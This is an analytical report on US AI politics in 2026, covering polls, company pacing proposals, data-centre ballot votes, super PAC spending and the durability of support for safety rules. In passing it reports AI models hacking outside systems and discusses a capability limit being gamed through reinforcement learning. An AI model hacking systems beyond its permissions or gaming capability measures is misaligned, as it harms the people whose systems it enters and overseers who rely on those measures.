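| AI is developing too fast | 63 (YouGov, July 2026) | 64 (AP-NORC, September 2026) |
| Caution or safety matters more than speed or leadership | About 80 (Fox News, December 2025) | 81 (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |

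Only the first row repeats a question from the same pollster, so it is the best test of whether opinion changed after the call. The other two rows compare polls with different wordings and samples, and the result depends on which earlier poll is used. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, which would make September look like a fall. The polls show no sign of a large shift after the call.

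The larger shift in opinion came before the essay was published in September 2026, so the essay did not cause it. The share expecting more harm than good from AI in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's trend tables.

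The question about daily life is an imperfect test, though, because Amodei and Coxon warned about disaster, and someone could start to fear extinction without changing their mind about chatbots at school or work. Quinnipiac's question on human survival would be a better measure, but it needs an earlier result for comparison. The 73 percent may also be a little high because people answered soon after weeks of alarming news.

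The public's main fear also differed from the leaders'. Amodei's central example was a group of agents acting on their own. In Quinnipiac's poll, however, 52 percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents.

The gap between the parties may have widened. In YouGov's July poll, 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. Trump opposed a slowdown between the two polls, which may explain the change. However, the pollsters recruit people differently and may not sort them into parties in the same way, so one of the polls would have to be repeated to confirm that the gap widened.

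### Agreeing with people one does not trust

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Yet 77 percent wanted AI development to stop or slow down, which is roughly what those leaders had asked for. Many people must have held both views, and simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible share:

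77 + 74 − 100 = 51 percent.

So at least half of Americans agreed with the leaders about pace but did not trust them. By the same calculation, at least 60 percent supported independent safety standards but did not trust the leaders. These people would probably give little weight to a company's promise to slow down unless someone outside the company could check it.

Public distrust also predated the events of September. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. September gave people further reasons for distrust. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

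Most people supported requiring companies to meet independent standards, but the accord relied on companies' promises and set no penalty for breaking them.

### The two proposals of 30 November

On 30 November both companies went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider limits on the pace of development. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

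Six weeks is between 6 and 12 percent of the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. The delay was still a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and more than any competitor had announced.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise over time. Amodei wanted to restrict how quickly models improve, whereas OpenAI's plan would let a company reach a limit as fast as it liked and then require it to wait. A speed restriction alone would delay models from becoming far more capable than people but would not prevent it.

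Any limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before seeing each next word, gives a probability to every word that might follow. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that assigns each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words, and a model that assigns each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set score without better safeguards.

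Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

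### What had changed by early December

The call had led to no federal law by early December. Congress was still negotiating over state laws and the testing of frontier models, and the Democrats, who won both houses in November, would not take control until January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, but the investigation had begun that summer, before Amodei's essay.

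The main federal results were the accord and a new channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September. The channel comes closest to Amodei's third step, though it limits neither country's AI development. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised.

Most Americans had thought for months that AI was moving too fast, but their concern had not led to a White House meeting. Politicians could ignore it because few voters treated AI as a priority. A warning from the people who build AI was harder to ignore, and 17 days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed a document at the White House. But the companies' commitments were voluntary, so Anthropic could abandon its 14-day wait if a competitor that had made no commitments began to catch up.

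## Data centres and AI in the November 2026 elections

Some American towns had begun refusing to host data centres well before AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. Data centres are the warehouses full of computers that AI runs on, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40. Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day, and commentators immediately disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the result.

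### From town meetings to the ballot

Public opinion turned against data centres within about a year. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a news site, that found the public evenly split, with 44 percent in favour. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The polls came from different organisations, but differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large change.

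The first signs that data centres could affect elections came in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that voters linked data centres to higher electricity bills, and that this helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats also won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity companies in Georgia.

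On 7 April 2026, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city near Milwaukee, backed a rule that voters must approve any new tax increment financing district above $10 million. In such a district, a city pays for works such as roads and pipes and recovers the money from the extra property tax the development brings. A residents' group had collected 1,000 signatures for the rule. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage already had a $15 billion data centre project in the city, which included a $458 million district. The rule does not affect that project, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year*. Business groups had sued, and city officials said they largely agreed with them. A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might not stand.

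Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people near Los Angeles, went further in June. Its voters approved a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88 percent, and only another vote can reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. An Australian investment firm had proposed a 50-megawatt data centre that would have paid the city about $5 million a year in tax, or roughly $80 per resident. The project's backers withdrew it, and the city council voted unanimously to put the ban on the ballot, so few local politicians argued against the ban.

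Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes in November and Illinois held seven, as Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports. Campaigners in Ohio had wanted a statewide ban on centres above 25 megawatts, which needed more than 413,000 signatures by 1 July. In November, Ohioans voted town by town instead. The measures varied a great deal:

| Place | Date | Proposal | Result |
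|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April | Voters must approve tax financing districts above $10 million | Passed |
| Monterey Park, California | June | Permanent ban on data centres | Passed |
| Piqua, Ohio | November | Ban on data centres | Passed |
| Sunbury, Ohio | November | Ban on data centres above 25 megawatts | Passed |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | November | Voters must approve developments above $450 million | Passed |
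| Boulder City, Nevada | November | Permission for data centres in a nearby valley | Failed |
| Harwood, North Dakota | November | Extra review of industrial projects, including data centres | Failed |

Harwood was the industry's only win by most counts, though Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also voted to remove the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project. Several of the Illinois questions were only advisory.

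The 40 results are not a random sample of American towns, because opponents mostly chose where to hold votes and had little reason to organise one where they expected to lose. The towns that voted may not have been unusual, though. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and several Ohio towns passed their measures with more than 70 percent of the vote.

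Opposing a data centre did not guarantee a candidate victory. In Utah's June primaries, the state legislator Karianne Lisonbee campaigned against Representative Blake Moore over a proposed data centre called Stratos. Moore won without opposing the project, though he said local communities should have a say over water, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

### How much of the anger was about AI

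Voters' main objection was that data centres might raise electricity prices, according to Reason. They also worried about water, noise and the loss of farmland. Developers had moved into rural areas to find land, which brought conservative farmers and ranchers together with left-leaning environmental groups (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). In New Mexico, ranchers and pecan growers in a severe drought worried about their water rights near a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI were building.

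Tax breaks also caused anger. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and Good Jobs First, a research group, projects that this will cost the state about $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural counties were losing schools for lack of money while the state gave billions to data centres.

Most of these objections would also apply to a data centre that stored photographs or streamed films. The Port Washington and Janesville rules cover any large development, and a 25-megawatt limit applies regardless of what the computers do. None of the measures in the table requires a company to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident. Legislators can therefore infer very little from a vote for one of them about whether the voter wants safety-oriented AI policy.

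Opinions of AI probably still affected how much disruption from data centres people would accept. Someone who expects AI to eliminate their job has little reason to accept higher bills for it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen blamed the industry's unpopularity on both the data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". One campaign advert in Montana did address AI directly, with the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

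Supporters of data centres pointed to benefits that many residents would not notice. President Trump emphasised jobs, tax revenue and competition with China. Building trades unions, whose members worked on many of the sites, sent people to town meetings to answer complaints. But construction workers often come from elsewhere, and the benefits of AI go to users all over the world, while the noise and the demand for water affect the area around the data centre.

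A ballot measure also removes the protection companies usually have when most voters oppose them but care more about other issues. In a congressional election, someone who dislikes data centres has to weigh them against the economy, immigration and party loyalty. In Sunbury, Ohio, the data centre was a separate question, so even voters who considered it a minor issue could vote against it without giving up anything else they cared about.

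### Who spent the money

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million to campaign for light regulation and one national AI law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First followed some months later to campaign for stronger safeguards. Much of its money came from Anthropic and its employees.

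Populist groups entered later and are hostile to political spending by any AI company. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) sets out each side's donors and results.

| Group | Main donors | Main aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | One national law with light rules | Lost all three competitive races it entered, and won mostly in safe seats |
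| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, AI company employees | Binding rules for frontier developers | Four Democrats won, and four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Limits on AI companies' power | All 11 of their targets lost |

The split only partly follows company lines. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together gave more than $2 million to Public First's main super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Some OpenAI staff were therefore funding opponents of their own president's group. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, though the condition may not cover the whole sum. In the second quarter of 2026 the nonprofit sent nearly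 $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, the Public First super PAC that supports Democrats.

Super PACs report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, but the totals depend on which groups a researcher includes. Gage uses $72.3 million up to 6 November, of which $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. On Gage's figures, the side that wanted more regulation spent about 60 percent more on candidates. Leading the Future, on the other side, had raised more money early on and still had just over $20 million when the election ended.

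A much larger figure in the press, $250 million, combines AI and cryptocurrency spending. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates supported by the two industries had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million of that on Ohio's Senate race alone, so the $74.7 million is a poor measure of AI spending.

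Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Estimates range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the network's other general election spending went to safe seats. White has described this as a strategy of backing near-certain winners to gain their loyalty and improve the group's win rate. A super PAC's overall win rate is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

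The populists' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Gage warns that most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their 11 wins involved ten politicians, nine of them Republicans. Public First is a better comparison because the same network supported candidates of both parties. All four of its Democrats on Gage's list won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one of its five Republicans to win. Party predicted the results much better than money did. The Democratic winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety law and will now represent San Francisco in Congress.

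Super PACs can influence politicians without changing many votes. The cryptocurrency industry's spending in 2024 frightened members of Congress who might have regulated it, and Leading the Future copied that model. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Fortune that such spending is partly meant to show other politicians what happens to those who push for regulation without the industry. The spending is a weaker warning when the candidates it targets win.

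### The race in New York's 12th district

The most expensive test of that strategy was the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan on 23 June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one candidate, Alex Bores, a state assembly member and a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million to support him.

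Other counts are lower. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Rogelberg's total is probably higher because it includes allied groups, such as one funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. By Sledge's count, two networks with national ambitions put 42 percent of their primary money into one district:

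21.3 / 50.7 = 0.42.

Micah Lasher, whom neither side supported, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores, a supporter of the RAISE Act, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the act and supported a pause in building data centres.

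The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that he finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest in this explanation. The $19 million of favourable advertising in response to the attacks could also have made Bores much better known, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the attacks.

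The race also disappointed Public First's side, which had wanted to show that a politician could win by championing AI regulation. AI may not have mattered enough to most voters. Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Stanciuc reports that in NBC News's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress, and 76 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Television networks have often shared exit polls, so both figures may come from the same one.

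In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, however, Hashim (2026), who writes for Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Several October polls support this. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent named AI as the country's most important problem, and an NBC poll also found 3 percent for AI data centres.

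The 56 percent and 3 percent figures can both be accurate because they come from different questions. According to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the exit poll let people rate several issues as major factors, and larger shares gave that answer for government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. A voter who rated all four as major would count towards the 56 percent but would probably name the cost of living if allowed only one answer.

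Neither figure measures how many votes changed. For AI to decide a vote, the person must have chosen differently than they would have done without it. Suppose that 3 percent of voters cared most about AI, that two thirds of them voted Democratic because of it, and that they would otherwise have split evenly. The effect on the Democrats' margin would be:

0.03 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

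A shift of one percentage point can decide a very close race but cannot explain a national swing that flipped more than 40 House seats. If AI was the top issue for only 0.5 percent of voters, its effect would be less than 0.2 points. This calculation leaves out the far larger number of people for whom AI was a secondary reason.

CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Many did not have to choose between their party and their opposition to data centres, because Republican politicians had also changed their positions. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data centre permits, and a super PAC that Trump supported attacked Democrats over their links to data centres.

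The exit poll may also be weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than it seems. Stanciuc says the question was about "AI and data centres", but CBS News and Reason say it was about AI data centres. If CBS News and Reason are right, the 56 percent measures concern about data centres and leaves out most of what worries AI researchers.

Newsweek noted that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans had records that favoured rapid AI adoption. That figure means little without the share among Republicans who kept their seats, since Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres more than Democrats did. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power, a campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. This advantage does not show that the issue gained Democrats votes.

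Campaigns' behaviour is stronger evidence, because they were spending money to win. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. In almost half of the most competitive House races, the Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in the messages it publishes for outside groups to use. But operatives in both parties told the New York Post that the message performed poorly. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who did not, though candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to try the message.

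The evidence supports Hashim's judgement more than the claim that the midterms were an AI election. But AI could have added to other complaints that did move votes. A voter angry about a $40 rise in their electricity bill may blame a data centre, the governor who gave it a tax break or the president, and will tell a pollster that the issue was the cost of living. CBS News (2026) found that economic issues had hurt Republicans most. Data centres gave Democrats a local example of a problem they were already campaigning on.

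### What the winners proposed

Governors can act soonest on data centres, and several have promised to. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after taking a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott in Texas, wants to stop new projects until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine have also called for pauses, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had already ordered a one-year ban on large data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of the country's planned growth in data centre capacity.

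These plans could slow AI companies more than any safety law in force, because training and running models takes enormous amounts of computing. But a pause would apply equally to careful and careless developers, and companies could build in another state or abroad instead. A pause would also give officials no information about what the models can do.

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan proposed rules for the models themselves. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that she and Jay Obernolte introduced that summer. Under the updated version, independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, developers would report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the government could pause a model if its developer had not done enough about catastrophic risk. Trahan argued that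 voters had asked for such rules on election day. This is a generous reading, since the votes were about water and zoning, but the polls on safety standards described earlier support the same conclusion more directly.

Democrats are much less united on AI than their victory suggests. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes several groups. Progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders want bans on new data centres and taxes to protect workers. Business-friendly members prefer agreements in which a developer pays for local benefits. Some want to start with widely supported rules, such as a federal version of the disclosure laws in California and New York, while others want independent audits of frontier developers and limits on chip exports. A party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan." Building unions, traditional Democratic allies, have good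 reason to oppose the bans that progressives want.

The president's veto limits all of these groups. On the day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. On those numbers, they would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, two thirds of each house would have to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted:

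Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans.

House: 290 − 261 = 29 Republicans.

Hashim still expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and narrower limits on state laws. He also thought Trump might sign such a bill, because AI companies were becoming less hostile to regulation and the defeat could discredit the advisers who had opposed it. Two weeks later Trump said the country opposed "any form of robust regulation", which counts against this prediction, but he was not threatening to veto a particular bill.

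Without Trump's signature, Democrats can hold hearings, demand documents from companies, block nominees in the Senate and bargain over spending, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, promised before the election to call AI chief executives before Congress. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump needs, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025.

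Trump would probably sign an AI bill most readily if it turned the existing state disclosure rules into one national law that overrode them, since he has asked for a single standard. Democrats who campaigned against AI companies would find that bill the hardest to support.

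## How lasting public support for AI safety rules is

Any AI safety law that Congress passes in 2027 will have to outlast the anger that helped produce it. Companies will complain about its costs, and Republicans and Democrats may take opposite sides once one party can claim the credit. Public support for AI rules has grown and crosses party lines, but there is much less evidence about what people would give up for them.

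### Support since late 2025

In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The share wanting more had risen six points since December 2025. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the rise is probably real but may be small.

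Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more regulation of AI, as did 62 percent of frequent AI users and 57 percent of people who love the technology. Frequent users were also more hopeful than anxious about AI (40 percent against 26 percent). Many people who expect good things from AI therefore still want more regulation.

Users' views matter because a strict law would inconvenience them most, and there are many of them. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 53 percent of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week. If using AI made people much less interested in regulation, support would shrink as more people started using it. Frequent users were only four points less likely than the average adult to want more regulation, which suggests any effect is small.

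California's SB 53 took effect between the two Navigator polls, and Illinois passed its own law. Wlezien's thermostat model would therefore predict a fall in demand for more regulation, but demand rose. One explanation is that the amount of regulation people want grew faster than the amount they got. Another is that few people noticed laws about safety plans and incident reports. The second would make the laws less likely to last, because voters who do not know that a law exists will not object if Congress overrides it.

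Opinion has been steadier outside the United States. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of a 32-country survey, reports that attitudes to AI have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The recent American rise may therefore be due more to American events, such as the Hugging Face attack and the fights over data centres, than to the technology itself.

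People who have thought little about AI risk can change their minds quickly. The Harvard event described earlier was an hour-long discussion with Nate Soares, whose book argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. A persuasive speaker who disagreed with Soares might have lowered the newcomers' estimates. The second survey came right after the discussion, so it cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

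### How much voters care

Navigator also asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest rise of any issue. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44) and health care (41). Other October polls had the same top issues. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the top priorities.

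Very few people name AI when they are asked for an important issue without a list to choose from. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports answers to an open question the company has asked for decades. From March to September 2026, no more than 1 percent of Americans in any month named the advance of computers or technology. In September, 31 percent named an economic problem, 30 percent the government or poor leadership, and 10 percent immigration. The September interviews began on the 1st, before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so a later poll might show a higher figure for technology.

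Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in polling by Blue Rose Research. This could be consistent with Gallup's September results, in which abortion and the environment were also at 1 percent and guns were lower still, because AI can outrank all of these issues and still be the main concern of very few people.

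Abortion also shows that an issue can rank low on Gallup's list and still matter politically. Campaigners on both sides have spent decades building groups of voters who will reject a candidate over abortion alone. AI safety has the support of wealthy donors and well-known scientists, but so far there is little sign of voters who would reject a candidate over that issue alone.

Attention to an issue can also fall while the problem remains. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86 percent of Gallup's respondents named an economic problem. In July 2020 only 9 percent did, although unemployment was above 10 percent, because the pandemic and protests over racism dominated the news. AI's 21 percent in October 2026 followed months of hacking incidents and public warnings. It could fall during a quiet year or a new war and rise again after a serious accident.

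In the spring of 2026, 6 percent of senior congressional aides expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93 percent expected inflation to be, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). They were roughly right at the time. If aides still hold this view in 2027, they will advise their members that weakening an AI law carries little electoral risk.

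### What people choose when they have to choose

Most polls let people ask for safety without giving anything up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made people choose between regulations with different aims. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited respondents from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, sex and education.

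The survey contained a conjoint experiment, in which people compare packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, and it had three features:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who writes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
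| Level | National | International |

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war. They chose one proposal from every pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the proposals' features varied at random, those for safety and those for innovation were otherwise alike on average. If people chose the safety proposals more often, it must have been because of their purpose.

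People chose proposals with a safety purpose 12 percentage points more often than proposals with an innovation purpose, or about 56 percent of the time against 44. This understates the preference a little, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so neither purpose could win. In the other 57 percent, where safety competed directly with innovation, the safety proposal's share of wins was about:

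0.50 + 0.06 / 0.57 = 0.605, or 61 percent.

The experiment's 61 to 39 lead is clear, but far smaller than those in ordinary polls. In *Trump and AI*, an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters in September 2026, 76 percent put safety first and 12 percent put innovation first. People in the experiment also weighed who would write the rules and at what level, as voters do when they judge a real bill, so their answers are probably the better guide to how a safety law would do in a contested campaign.

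The other two features mattered about a quarter as much as purpose. On average, people preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, and international rules to national ones, by about three points each. Brazilians, however, slightly preferred rules written by firms. The safety preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China. In China it was small enough to be due to chance.

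International rules were popular in five of the seven countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Opinion in these two countries matters most because Amodei's third step, an agreement between democratic governments and China, needs the consent of both.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's left-right political views did not affect which proposals they chose. People favoured safety more if they saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. Well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers also preferred safety, but less strongly than other people, and they were more supportive of government rules. Most of them are not AI researchers or company leaders, so their answers are weak evidence about the elites who negotiate AI laws.

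Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to last. This is plausible, but they ran the survey only once and did not follow any law over time. They compare AI with nuclear power, where opinion on regulation has moved sharply with perceived risk and major events. If AI is similar, support could fall after several years without an accident. The phrase "safety against AI harms" was also broad, and in the questions about work it could mean protection from losing a job, which is outside safety-oriented AI policy.

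The experiment didn't attach a price to any of the proposals, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The only drawback mentioned in Quinnipiac's question on independent standards was slower development, which mainly affects companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce's question on SB 1047 was misleading about who would pay.

Opponents of a safety law would do best to argue that it would slow medical progress, which voters care about. Half of Navigator's respondents picked health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, compared with 36 percent who picked the economy. A campaign claiming that safety tests would delay cancer treatments would therefore target the benefit people value most. Supporters could answer that the state laws apply only to a few general-purpose models and do not hold up medical research, but that is harder to explain in a 30-second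 advert.

### Whether the parties will divide

Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI policy. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 51 percent of adults said they agreed with neither party on the issue. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an NBC News poll in March found the same distrust of both parties. But voters in that poll were fairly united about AI itself, with 57 percent saying its costs outweighed its benefits and 34 percent saying the opposite.

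Zaller's account implies that party leaders could end this agreement. *Trump and AI* gives an early test, because its interviews took place on 15 and 16 September, just after President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Among Republicans, 73 percent still put safety first and 18 percent put innovation first, close to the 80 and 10 percent among Democrats. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI and 42 percent were unsure, while 77 percent approved of his performance overall.

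Some of these Republicans knew that they differed from the president. Forty-two percent thought Trump put innovation first, so the smallest share who held both views is:

73 + 42 − 100 = 15 percent.

At least 15 percent of Republicans put safety first while believing that their president did not. But two days is a short time for a leader's message to reach voters, and the many who were unsure about Trump's policy are the most likely to follow him later. They could as easily follow him towards regulation, since by November he was saying he did not mind guardrails.

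Parties can also block a law their voters agree on. When the Great American AI Act appeared, Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and that Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical too. Other opponents of the bill had better reasons. But in 2027 and 2028, Republicans will be similarly tempted to deny Democrats a success.

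The 2028 presidential election could bring a sharper division. Harbath reports that 81 percent of voters call it essential or important for the candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and protecting jobs. Agreeing to a particular restriction is much harder than having a plan. In August, Axios (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders' call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one gave a direct answer. The others' reluctance to answer directly may reflect donors or uncertainty about the technology as much as voters, but it suggests that ambitious politicians do not think they can safely rely on public support for a halt.

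### Whether to ally with the backlash

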